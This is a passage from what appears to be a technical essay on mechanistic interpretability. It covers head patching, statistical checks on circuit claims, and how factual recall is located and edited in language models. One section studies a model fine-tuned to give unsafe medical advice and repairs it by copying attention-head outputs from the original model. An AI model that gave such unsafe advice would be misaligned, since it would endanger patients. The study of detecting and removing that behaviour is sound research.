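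The next experiment tested which components retrieve the fact on the recall route. This required a model that had learned the form of the task but not the fact in question. The experiment relied on the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A starred with B" usually doesn't learn that B starred with A. The task model was trained on each pair of actors in one order only, and the relation model on both orders. The task model was then tested on the order it had not been trained on, with weights copied in from the relation model at the last token.

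Copying the output matrices of the attention layers and the MLPs worked almost as well as copying the MLPs and all of attention, so the query, key and value matrices added little. In Gemma and Llama, the last quarter of the layers was enough for most of the effect. Without the output matrices, accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

When Nief and colleagues started from the pretrained model, it also needed attention weights from the task model, at both the actor's name and the last token. The attention weights seem to have learned the form of the question, while the output matrices and late MLPs learned the particular facts. Nief and colleagues swapped whole output matrices, each covering all the heads in a layer, so their results don't show how much each head contributed. The results do show that a head's weights may be too coarse a unit, because the matrices that direct its attention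 and the one that writes its output can learn different things.

The top-five measure is generous. In one example, Gemma with tuned weights only at the last token gave "John" a probability of 90.1% and the correct answer, "Uta", 0.8%. This counted as a success because "Uta" ranked fifth. Nief and colleagues chose the measure because grafted models often give high probability to common words, perhaps because mixing old and new weights makes the predictions less certain. They found the same pattern with stricter and looser limits, though each single route was weaker under the stricter ones.

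### Repairing a model tuned on bad medical advice

In a small exploratory experiment in 2026, a researcher copied outputs in the opposite direction, from the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into a tuned version that had learned to give bad medical advice. The researcher divided the model into 784 heads and 224 MLP slices. A greedy search selected 17 units, all of them heads in layers 12 to 19, while checking that answers to science questions didn't suffer. A language model then rated written answers to 36 new medical questions, with no indication of which version had produced them.

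| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Tuned model with 17 heads' outputs from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |

Tuning reduced the number of safe answers by 27, and copying the heads' outputs restored 24 of them, a removal share of 89%. The removal share is 100% if unsafe answers are counted instead.

The experiment doesn't establish the recovery share, which requires copying the 17 heads from the tuned model into the original. The researcher instead added a single direction, the average difference between the two models' internal states, to the original model. The researcher's description of the effect as one-sided, able to remove the bad behaviour from the tuned model but not to produce it in the original, is based on this test.

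The heads that repaired the model were not the ones that training had changed most. Across the units, the rank correlation between the size of the weight change and the effect on behaviour was −0.167. We would expect this if the heads mainly passed on changes made elsewhere, as in the example with the unchanged head. However, the search measured effects only for the 200 units with the largest weight changes. If the correlation covers only those units, their narrow range of weight changes could hide a relation that exists across the whole model.

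The researcher's descriptions of the training and the search also conflict. If the tuning changed only the MLPs' output matrices, as the researcher writes, none of the 17 heads would have new weights. But then the 200 most changed units would all have been MLP slices, and no head could have entered the search. Either the tuning also changed attention weights, or the search differed from its description. Until this is resolved, the 17 heads can't serve as a clear example of heads whose weights stayed the same.

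Scores on multiple-choice questions did not match the safety of the written answers. The score was the logit of the safe answer minus that of the unsafe one. The repaired model scored 14.2, far below the original's 25.6, although its written answers were nearly as safe. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt gave a score of 12.7 but only 10 safe written answers, and adding three example answers gave a score of 11.7 and 23 safe written answers. On the multiple-choice screen, the 17 heads raised the score by 8.0 logits for medical questions and by 4.3 for unrelated science questions. Part of the medical improvement may therefore have been a general shift towards the marked answer.

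The contrast was sharpest for the added direction. It lowered the original model's multiple-choice score from 25.1 to −0.2, so by this measure the bad behaviour was fully in place. A random direction of the same size lowered the score only to 19.9. But with the added direction, the model still gave 9 safe answers out of 15 and only 2 unsafe ones, compared with 14 safe answers before and 12 with the random direction.

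This is a reason for caution when a head's share of the change is based on internal measures. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) copied single heads' outputs from harmful tuned models into the base model and measured how far the residual stream moved towards a direction associated with misalignment. Such a score can rank heads, but the medical experiment shows that a shift along a direction needn't produce the behaviour.

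The researcher presents the figures as worked examples rather than measurements, because they come from one random seed and few questions, and a language model judged the answers. With 36 questions, a rate of 75% safe answers has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. In a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, copying 14 units raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original. The removal share was therefore 76%, but only after the researcher loosened a limit that had stopped the search at five units. On the same 30 questions, the repaired Qwen model gave 25 safe answers and its original gave 22, so its removal share would exceed 100%.

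### When two models are close enough for copying

Copying a head's output from one model to another makes sense only if both use the same internal coordinates, so that a given direction in the residual stream means the same thing in each. Suppose a head in one model writes (3, 0), and the first number is added to the answer's logit. A second model is identical except that the two coordinates are swapped, so its head writes (0, 3) and the second number is added to the logit. The head adds 3 to the answer's logit in both models, but copying its output from the second model into the first would add 0. Copying weights has the same problem, because weights read and write in their own model's coordinates.

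Two models trained separately could differ in this way. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the coordinates start out the same and change only as much as training moves them. The researcher in the medical experiment expected copying to work with LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen, but doubted it would work after all the weights had changed. Evidence from FLoat-7B suggests it can. Prakash and colleagues tuned that model without LoRA, and its value fetchers still raised Llama-7B to the tuned model's level. Nief and colleagues also changed all the weights of their models, and grafts at only two positions came close to full performance.

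Heads also seem to keep their roles when a base model is trained into an assistant. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) identified heads in assistant models that attend to an answer letter hinted at in the prompt. In each base model, the strongest of the corresponding heads ranked first or second for this attention among all heads in a range of layers. These rankings show where the heads attend but not what effect they have, because the study didn't patch single heads in the base models.

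Some common checks can't detect a difference in coordinates. One is how often the two models agree on the most likely next token. In the medical experiment, the original and tuned models agreed in 83% of cases on unrelated questions, but the two models in the example above would always agree, and copying between them would still fail. *Seen but Unsaid* checked the size of the residual stream. After copying, between 1% and 5% of items fell outside the base model's normal range, compared with 2% without copying. This check can reveal outputs that are too large or too small, but it can't distinguish (3, 0) from (0, 3), which have the same length.

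A more direct check would be to run both models on neutral text and fit a linear map from one model's residual stream to the other's. If the best map leaves nearly every direction unchanged, the coordinates match. Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by copying attention weights, as Chhabra and colleagues did for single IOI heads. Attention weights refer only to token positions, which mean the same thing in both models regardless of the stream's coordinates. However, this experiment leaves out any change in what the head carries from those positions.

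A successful copy is evidence of compatibility, because an output in the wrong coordinates would seldom move the score to the tuned model's level. A recovery share near zero is harder to interpret. The head may play no part in the gain, or the base model may be unable to use its output.

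## Controls, stability and specificity of a claimed share

Large shares can also be misleading, because researchers usually pick a few heads out of hundreds or thousands for their large measured effects, and some of those effects are large by chance. Even if none of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B affected a task, and each estimate had an independent, normally distributed error, the largest estimate would be about 3.2 standard errors above zero on average, and the top five would average about 2.9.

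Suppose a researcher tests each head on 100 questions, and disabling a useless head changes ten answers, each equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The chance that all ten go from right to wrong is 1 in 1,024. Among 1,024 useless heads, we would therefore expect one where disabling it lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points by chance.

One remedy is a stricter threshold, such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false discovery among 1,024 heads below 5%, a head's estimate must be 3.9 standard errors above zero, instead of 1.6 for a single test. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that statisticians develop multiple-testing methods for circuits, since researchers may screen thousands of neurons at once.

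Li and colleagues derive a similar limit for their estimates of direct effects. With N heads and n independent prompt pairs, all N estimates are within

ν · √(2 ln(2N/δ) / n)

of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ν measures how much a head's effect varies between pairs. For δ = 5%, the limit is 2.7ν/√n for one head, 4.4ν/√n for the 384 heads of Pythia-410M and 4.6ν/√n for 1,024 heads. Screening more heads therefore raises the limit only slowly, and a larger number of prompts can make up for it.

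### Measuring the share on new prompts

A strict threshold keeps out most useless heads, but it exaggerates the effects of the heads that pass. Suppose the true effect of removing a head is a 2-point drop in score, and the standard error is 3 points. The head passes the threshold of 3.9 standard errors only if its estimated effect is at least 11.7 points, almost six times the true effect.

The solution is to choose the heads using one set of prompts and measure their share on another. The errors on the new prompts did not affect which heads were chosen, so they don't bias the share upward.

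Bair and colleagues chose their maths heads on 100 GSM8K problems and reported results on the full dataset. Their strongest evidence against luck comes from heads chosen on a different dataset. Heads chosen on plain arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points, almost as much as the 40.6 points for heads chosen on GSM8K itself. Heads chosen on one set of Python problems lowered the score on another, HumanEval, by 15.9 points.

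Li and colleagues ran 99 searches on shuffled labels, and none matched the original result. This gives a p-value of 1/100, the lowest possible with 99 repetitions. Repeating the search itself is important because testing only the chosen heads on shuffled data would have ignored the advantage of picking the best of many sets of heads.

### A confidence interval for a ratio

Both parts of a share are uncertain, the change that the heads account for and the total change. The bootstrap handles both:

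1. From the new prompts, draw a sample of the same size, allowing repeats.
2. Divide the average change due to the heads by the average total change in that sample.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

The heads stay the same throughout, so the interval doesn't include the uncertainty about which heads to choose.

When the total change is well away from zero, a formula gives nearly the same answer. For n prompts and an estimated share R,

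standard error of R ≈ SD(recovered change − R · total change) / (average total change · √n).

Suppose the total change averages 4 logits over 100 prompts and the heads recover 3, a share of 75%. Each amount has a standard deviation of 2 logits, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The standard deviation in the formula is then 1.2 logits, so the standard error is 3 percentage points and the 95% interval is about 69% to 81%. Treating the two averages as independent would make the interval about twice as wide.

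If the averages were 0.4 and 0.3 logits with the same spread, the standard error would be 30 points. The formula would also be unreliable, because the average total change would be only two standard errors from zero. In some bootstrap samples, that average would be close to zero or negative, and the ratio could then take almost any value.

Li and colleagues met this problem when they compared heads chosen on letters with heads chosen on written reports. They subtracted the effect of random heads from each set's effect, then divided one result by the other. They gave no interval if more than 5% of the bootstrap samples were unstable. For GPT-2, they could calculate the ratio in only 9 of 12 conditions, and three of those nine had no interval. Their GPT-2 average of 0.438 therefore omits the conditions where the denominator was too small.

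An interval for the average share also doesn't show how much the share varies between prompts. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders examined this variation for the IOI circuit. Recovery shares for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had shares in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

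The extreme values may be less worrying than they look, according to Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*). They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt in a task where GPT-2 small chooses a singular or plural verb. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 edges (connections from one component's output to one later component) missed the target by 27% of the total change, while a larger circuit missed it by about 80 times the total change. Such extreme ratios mostly occurred on prompts where the total change was close to zero. In absolute terms, the misses tended to be larger on prompts with a large total change.

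Tiny denominators explain the outliers better than the wide middle range for IOI. The IOI logit difference averages 3.56 and is positive on 99.3% of prompts, so most IOI ratios probably don't have a tiny denominator.

### Random sets of the same size and depth

Researchers compare the chosen heads with random sets of the same size to check whether any group of heads would have done as well. Li and colleagues drew 120 such sets per run and also matched them by layer.

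If the chosen heads have a much larger effect than nearly all random sets matched for size and depth, those two factors can't explain the difference. But when only a few heads matter, most random sets contain none of them, so a chosen set with a single important head could have a larger effect than most random sets. For example, if ten of 1,024 heads matter for a task, about 95% of random sets of five contain none of the ten.

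If removing a set of heads lowers performance much more than removing random heads, the set contains something important, but not every head in it has to be. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing just two of the maths heads, 16.21 and 15.13, lowers the GSM8K score by about 35 points, compared with about 6 points for five random heads. Adding any three useless heads to those two would still give a set with a much larger effect than five random heads.

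Comparing the chosen heads with random sets of heads doesn't correct for selection bias. If both are measured on the prompts used for the search, chance inflates the measured effect of the chosen heads but not that of the random ones.

### Heads that damage every task

Random sets also can't rule out that the whole model depends on the chosen heads, whatever the task. Bair and colleagues found several such heads, mostly in the first two layers, and call them universal heads. The table gives the change in points when they disabled one head at a time in Llama-3.1-8B.

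| Head | Maths | Coding | Swearing and rhyming | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| 1.29 (L1H29) | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| 1.31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −8.0 | −25.8 |

Disabling head 1.29 lowers the average score on two maths tests more than disabling all five heads chosen for maths, so it would look like the most important maths head in the model if only maths were tested. Disabling the five chosen heads lowers that average by about 50 points but lowers the general benchmarks by only 1 point.

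The model's answers also show that the problem isn't specific to maths. Without head 1.29, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K. On one set of coding problems, it answered every question with a function that tests whether a number is prime. Bair and colleagues suggest that universal heads support basic functions needed for coherent text. Head 0.31, for instance, attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text and may help later heads direct unneeded attention there.

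A large removal share on one task is weak evidence of what a head does. Researchers also have to measure the loss on other tasks, and their conclusion can depend on which tasks they choose. In Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, Bair and colleagues found heads that looked specific to WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Disabling one such head reduced the model to guessing on WMDP but did not lower its average on three general benchmarks. It also reduced the model to guessing on MMLU, a test of ordinary knowledge in a very similar format. The head therefore seems to help with the question format rather than with hazardous knowledge, and only a control task in the same format could show this.

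The format of the score matters for the same reason. In the medical-advice experiment with 17 heads, multiple-choice scores poorly predicted the safety of written answers.

### Would another search choose the same heads?

Bair and colleagues compared their Lasso search with a ranking made by disabling each head one at a time. Recall is the fraction of the top heads in that ranking that the Lasso also put at the top. The table shows averages over three random seeds for maths in Llama-3.1-8B.

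| Model evaluations | Recall, top 2 | Recall, top 5 | Recall, top 10 | GSM8K points lost (top 5 disabled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 40.6 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 44.1 |
| 300 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 52.4 |

With 100 evaluations, the two lists of five share fewer than two heads on average, and with 300 they share between two and three. Both overlaps are far larger than the average of about 0.02 heads that two random sets of five would share.

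Bair and colleagues attribute the low recall to two heads producing most of the effect, while the rest matter so little that noise determines which of them make the list. This fits the recall for the top five and top ten, but it doesn't fully explain the top two. If two heads clearly stood out, both methods should nearly always rank them first, yet recall for the top two is at most 0.67. It would be safer to claim a large effect for heads 16.21 and 15.13, which earlier research on arithmetic also identified, than for the full set of five.

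The evidence on circuits made of edges is more extensive. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and repeated the whole circuit search on each. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

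The average was 0.56, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8, or about 89 shared edges out of 100.

The selected edges are unstable partly because each edge's effect varies between prompts. The standard deviation was often about half the mean with exact patching, and often exceeded the mean with attribution patching. Averages can still be precise, since a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of only 1.6% of the mean over 1,000 independent prompts. Much of the instability probably comes from the cut-off, where many edges have such similar scores that tiny changes affect which are selected.

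Many of these circuits also reproduced the model poorly, which makes their instability matter less. In the bootstrap experiments, a circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 44% of prompts on average.

Li and colleagues compared three sets of heads, chosen with different random seeds, for letters in random order. The two least similar sets shared five of the nine heads that appeared in either set, a Jaccard index of 0.56. These results give no sign that heads are more stable than edges, even though each head combines many edges, but three sets are too few to settle the question.

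Better estimates can help. Wu and colleagues modified integrated gradients to multiply the slope at each step by the activation's change in that step, instead of multiplying the average slope by the total change. Suppose an activation changes by 0.9 while the slope is 1, then by 0.1 while the slope is 5. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope of 3 by the total change of 1 and gives 3. The new version gives the actual change in the score, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. In tests on four samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits found this way overlapped at least as much as those from integrated gradients.

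### Different wordings and different measurements

If a model handles different wordings in different ways, its circuits will differ between prompts however accurately they are estimated. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially but shared almost no edges with those in the other group. In one case, patching in a circuit from another prompt was meant to make plural verbs more likely, but it made singular verbs more likely.

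Méloux and colleagues found less sensitivity to wording. Circuits for paraphrased prompts had an average Jaccard index of 0.80, higher than for bootstrap samples, but the two averages cover different tasks because they didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. Wu and colleagues also found separate circuits for different templates on the other two tasks, IOI and completing a range of years. Researchers should therefore test a share on new templates as well as new prompts, and report it separately for each template.

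The share can also change when the circuit and the task stay the same. Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders got much higher values when they ablated the edges outside the circuit instead of whole head outputs. The median was well above 100% when they also distinguished between token positions, even though this version fits the proposed circuit best. Ablating at every token position gave lower values, and some combinations of choices gave values below 0%. Recovery was also higher when the repeated name came first than when it came second. A figure like 87% is hard to interpret without a description of these choices.

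### Formal tests for a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests:

- Preservation: on a random prompt, the circuit alone should be about as likely to score higher than the full model as to score lower. They allowed the probability to differ from 50% by up to 10 points.
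- Localisation: with the circuit knocked out, the remaining model's score should be statistically independent of the full model's score. If the two still rise and fall together, some relevant information lies outside the circuit.
- Minimality: every edge should matter. They added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from them. An edge of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than this.

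The tests covered six published circuits. Two come from Tracr models, where the correct circuit is known in advance. The induction and docstring circuits come from small transformers, and the other two come from GPT-2 small.

| Circuit | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, two circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continues a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
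| Docstring (predicts a variable name) | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (completes a range of years) | fail | fail | fail |

The preservation test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that always scores 0.01 logits below the model would fail, while one that scores 5 logits too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the rest would pass. A circuit can also pass the preservation or localisation test because there was too little data to detect a problem. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often this happens.

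Easier tests compared each circuit with 100 random circuits. To pass, a circuit must do better than at least 96 of them, which is evidence that it would beat more than 90% of all such circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits reproduced the model significantly better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. Knocking out any of the four circuits from trained models did significantly more damage than knocking out random edges from the rest of the model. So these circuits are far from arbitrary, even though they fail the strict tests.

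Knock-out results need careful interpretation, however. With patched values, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out only the IOI or greater-than circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same for the 26 IOI heads. The pattern disappeared when Shi and colleagues set the values to zero instead of patching them.

### How different sets can pass the same test

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about 50% from the greater-than circuit with little effect on how well either circuit reproduced the model.

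Two circuits can also match the full model about equally well while sharing few edges. Méloux and colleagues used different search settings on the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found one circuit with 28 edges and another with 10. The circuits shared only three edges, but their answers differed from the full model's on similar proportions of prompts, 19% and 20% respectively.

This can happen even with perfect measurements. In the "either suffices" version of the three-head example, head C adds 1 logit, and either A or B is enough to add the other 3.

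| Set | Recovery share (preservation) | Removal share (localisation) | Is every head needed within the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 100% | 25% | yes |
| B, C | 100% | 25% | yes |
| A, B, C | 100% | 100% | no, A or B can go |

The sets {A, C} and {B, C} both preserve the behaviour and contain no unnecessary heads. Neither localises it, because the head left out can still supply 3 logits. Including all three heads solves that problem but makes A or B unnecessary, so no set meets all three criteria. The IOI task has backup heads that work in a similar way, so Wang and colleagues may have described the circuit correctly even if it fails at least one strict test.

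Méloux and colleagues distinguish this situation, which they call non-identifiability, from instability. Instability can come from too few prompts or rough estimates, and better data may reduce it. With non-identifiability, several answers remain equally good however much data the researcher collects. They note that their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it.

A practical check is to disable the chosen heads and search again. If the first search found heads A and C, the second would find B, which still supplies 3 of the 4 logits.

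## What uneven shares say about where knowledge is stored

A head with a large, stable and specific share of a change may store none of the knowledge behind it. The shares come from replacing head outputs, but learned knowledge is in the weights, and a head can output a fact that it received from another component. Five of a thousand heads could therefore account for most of a model's score on a subject without containing what the model knows about it.

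### Four jobs behind one answer

To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", a model has to do at least three things, and a fourth if the question is multiple-choice:

- Storage: some weights have to link the Space Needle to Seattle.
- Retrieval: the model has to pick out the city and ignore other things it knows about the tower, such as its height.
- Routing: the information has to get from the end of the tower's name to the last token, where the model produces its answer. Only attention heads can move it there.
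- Format: if the options have letters, the model has to turn "Seattle" into the right letter.

A failure in any of these can reduce accuracy to chance. A large removal share therefore shows that a head is involved in the process, but not what it does.

### A head that gets all the credit

Suppose the score is the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris". At the end of the landmark's name, one MLP writes +2 for the Space Needle and −2 for the Eiffel Tower. One head copies this number to the last token of the prompt, where it becomes the score. Changing the landmark from the Eiffel Tower to the Space Needle then raises the score from −2 to +2.

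| Prompt | Intervention | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | Head's output from the Space Needle run | 2 |
| Space Needle | Head's output from the Eiffel Tower run | −2 |
| Space Needle | New MLP weights that write −2 for the Space Needle | −2 |

In the first two rows, the head has a recovery share and a removal share of 100%. No random set of other heads would have shares nearly as high, and the result would be the same on new prompts. Yet the head does the same thing for every landmark, and its weights contain nothing about Seattle. The third row shows that changing the MLP is enough to change the fact.

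The head would also get 100% of the credit if ten MLPs each wrote a tenth of the number. Credit can therefore be concentrated even when the model stores the knowledge in many places.

Conversely, credit can be evenly spread when a single head stores the fact. Suppose an early head links the Space Needle to Seattle in its own weights and writes +2 at the end of the name, and four later heads each copy a quarter of this to the last token. A researcher who patches heads only at the last token would give the four later heads 25% each and the early head nothing.

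### "Memory heads" in Pythia-1.4B

The names researchers give to heads can encourage readers to infer that a head stores knowledge because a change in behaviour is attributed to it. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for heads that favour learned facts over statements in the prompt. Their prompts stated a false capital and then asked for the real one, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They created 62,992 prompts by combining 248 countries with the capitals of other countries.

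They used direct projection to look for heads that promoted either the learned answer ("Warsaw") or the answer in the prompt ("London"). They then multiplied the value vectors of these heads by a factor α and kept the head of each kind with the strongest effect. In Pythia-1.4B, the head kept for the learned answer (the "memory head") was head 7 of layer 15. Setting its α to −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share of learned answers from 43% to 4%.

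A factor of −0.7 reverses the head's contribution as well as removing it. If the head normally adds 2 logits in favour of "Warsaw", ablation removes them, while a factor of −0.7 also makes the head subtract a further 1.4. The total shift is 3.4 logits, so the 86.2% overstates the effect of removing the head.

The experiment also measures a choice between two answers. With the head reversed, the model chooses "London", but it might still answer "Warsaw" if the prompt didn't mention London. Testing it with such a prompt would show whether it had lost access to the fact. Turning the head up raised the share of learned answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention alone may not be enough to strengthen learned answers, because other research places this knowledge in the MLPs.

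They also examined what the head can write by translating the strongest directions in the product of its value and output matrices into words. Many of these words concerned geography. This fits a head that specialises in places, but it doesn't show that the head's weights link Poland to Warsaw in particular. A second candidate for the memory head had a similar effect on the answers, but its words had a less clear theme.

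On CounterFact, a set of facts from many fields, the same intervention failed. The model gave fewer answers from memory, fewer from the prompt, and more that were neither. The head therefore has a role in answering questions about capitals but isn't a general switch between memory and context.

### Heads that retrieve from the prompt

Heads can also be essential for producing an answer that isn't stored in the model's weights. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) hid a sentence about a character in a long text and asked a question that shared few or no words with it. If the sentence connects Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, for example, the model has to answer "Yuki" to a question that doesn't name the tower. The model may need learned knowledge to connect the two, but it can get the name only from the prompt.

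Their method is a version of direct projection that separates the tokens a head reads from. For source position j, a head adds

φ_j = A_j · u · (W_O · W_V · x_j)

to the logit of the right answer, where A_j is its attention weight and u is the answer's unembedding vector. They add up φ over the hidden sentence and subtract the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the remaining text. A head that raises the answer's logit wherever it looks therefore gets a score near zero.

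Ablating a head meant replacing its query with an average query, so it could no longer direct its attention according to the question. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads reduced ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, from 0.401 to 0.000 on 800 new trials. Ablating 50 heads chosen by an older method, which selects heads that attend to the token the model then copies, reduced the score to 0.292. Ablating random heads made little difference.

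The ablation also hurt other tasks that depend on a long prompt. Accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on stories that require tracking an object. But it stayed close to normal on facts the model had learned in training (which country a city belongs to, and 100 questions about well-known subjects) and on simple sums. Across six models from three families, these heads consistently mattered much more for retrieval from the prompt than for recalling learned facts or doing simple sums.

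In a real counterpart to the Space Needle example, fifty heads have a removal share of essentially 100%, but they can't store the answers, because the answers are names that appear only in the prompt.

The result is weaker evidence that the heads store no learned facts at all. Replacing a query leaves the value and output matrices in place. If those matrices linked Paris to France, the head could still output the fact whenever the average query made it attend to "Paris". Replacing the head's whole output would be a stricter test.

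It is also safer to credit the 50 heads as a group than one by one. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, only two of the original top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B remained in the top ten.

### Hazardous knowledge or multiple-choice format?

A head that handles the format of a question can look as if it stores knowledge of a whole subject. This could easily have happened with certain heads in Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Without them, the models do no better than guessing on either the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP or the general-knowledge test MMLU. Bair and colleagues found that the same one or two heads caused most of the drop in WMDP scores in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the three fields the test covers.

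If the head stored the knowledge, it would have to contain most of what the model knows about three technical fields and all the subjects in MMLU. Bair and colleagues instead describe such heads as "knowledge-based multiple-choice" heads, which seems much more plausible. The three benchmarks whose average hardly changed include ARC-Challenge, which also consists of science questions. This may be because common evaluation software has the model choose a letter on WMDP and MMLU, but compares the probabilities of the full answers on ARC. Asking the WMDP questions without options would show whether the model still had the knowledge.

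No search method produced a large drop in Llama-3.1-8B. The heads found for the three fields overlapped, and none of them severely affected MMLU scores. Bair and colleagues suggest that heads for specific knowledge may appear only in larger models, but the weak effects in the 8B model give this little support. These effects also don't show that the model stores hazardous knowledge in many places, since several heads may be able to carry the same information to the answer.

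Bair and colleagues make a more limited claim about their method in general. They say it finds components that carry out a capability, not components that store individual facts.

### Tracing facts to MLPs

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt to locate stored facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of patching from a clean run into a corrupted one. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model usually stopped giving the right answer. Then they restored internal values from the clean run, one place at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered.

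In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered this probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. In the table, average recovery is largest at the last token of the subject's name.

| What they restored | Recovery (percentage points) | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after layer 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs | 1.6 | 9% |

At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more than the MLPs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt, much as in the Space Needle example.

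They supported this with a second test. They restored the residual stream in an early layer but kept the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The restored value lost most of its effect, so most of that effect had passed through those MLPs. Keeping the attention outputs at their corrupted values caused no comparable loss.

Meng and colleagues recognised that a trace of activations doesn't establish what the weights store, so they also tried to change individual facts in the weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats an MLP's output matrix W as a memory that returns a value vector when it receives a key vector. The key k* represents the subject, and the new value v* is a vector that makes the model give the new answer, for example "Paris" for the Space Needle. The edited matrix is

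W' = W + (v* − W k*) · (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k*),

where C describes which keys are common in ordinary text. For the subject's key, the fraction cancels and W' k* = v*. If C is the identity matrix, a key at right angles to k* returns the same value as before. The edit can therefore replace one fact while disturbing others as little as possible.

On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the model edited with ROME gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited sentence alone is weak evidence that ROME found the right place. Meng and colleagues put more weight on whether an edit carries over to other wordings and leaves similar subjects unchanged. On their project page, they distinguish saying a fact by rote from knowing it, because knowledge generalises across contexts.

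### Does tracing predict where edits work?

If causal tracing finds the layer where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best in that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, recalled correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers and found that many had their strongest effects outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers usually edit. They then edited each fact in nine different layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect in the same layer.

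In most layers, the correlation was close to zero, and in layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, it was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These two percentages are less striking than they look, because almost every edit worked. The average success score was above 96% in every layer except the last, so most of the variation must come from the gap between the last layer and the others, leaving very little for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The results were similar for success on paraphrases and the effect on similar subjects.

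Tracing was most useful when the edit closely resembled the tracing experiment, with noise on the subject's name and the original answer as the target. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation, and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better.

An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the original fact by overriding the layers that do. Suppose the middle layers add 4 logits in favour of "Seattle", and an edit in a later layer adds 10 in favour of "Paris". "Paris" now leads by 6 logits, although the link to Seattle is still intact. Hase and colleagues propose something similar, that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. They find this surprising, since later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

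Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where the internal values carry information about a fact, and editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Because the two are only weakly related, a successful edit can't confirm a trace, though the weak relation doesn't make the traces wrong. They edited only MLPs, so their results can't show whether heads or MLPs store more knowledge.

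### What later studies still use tracing for

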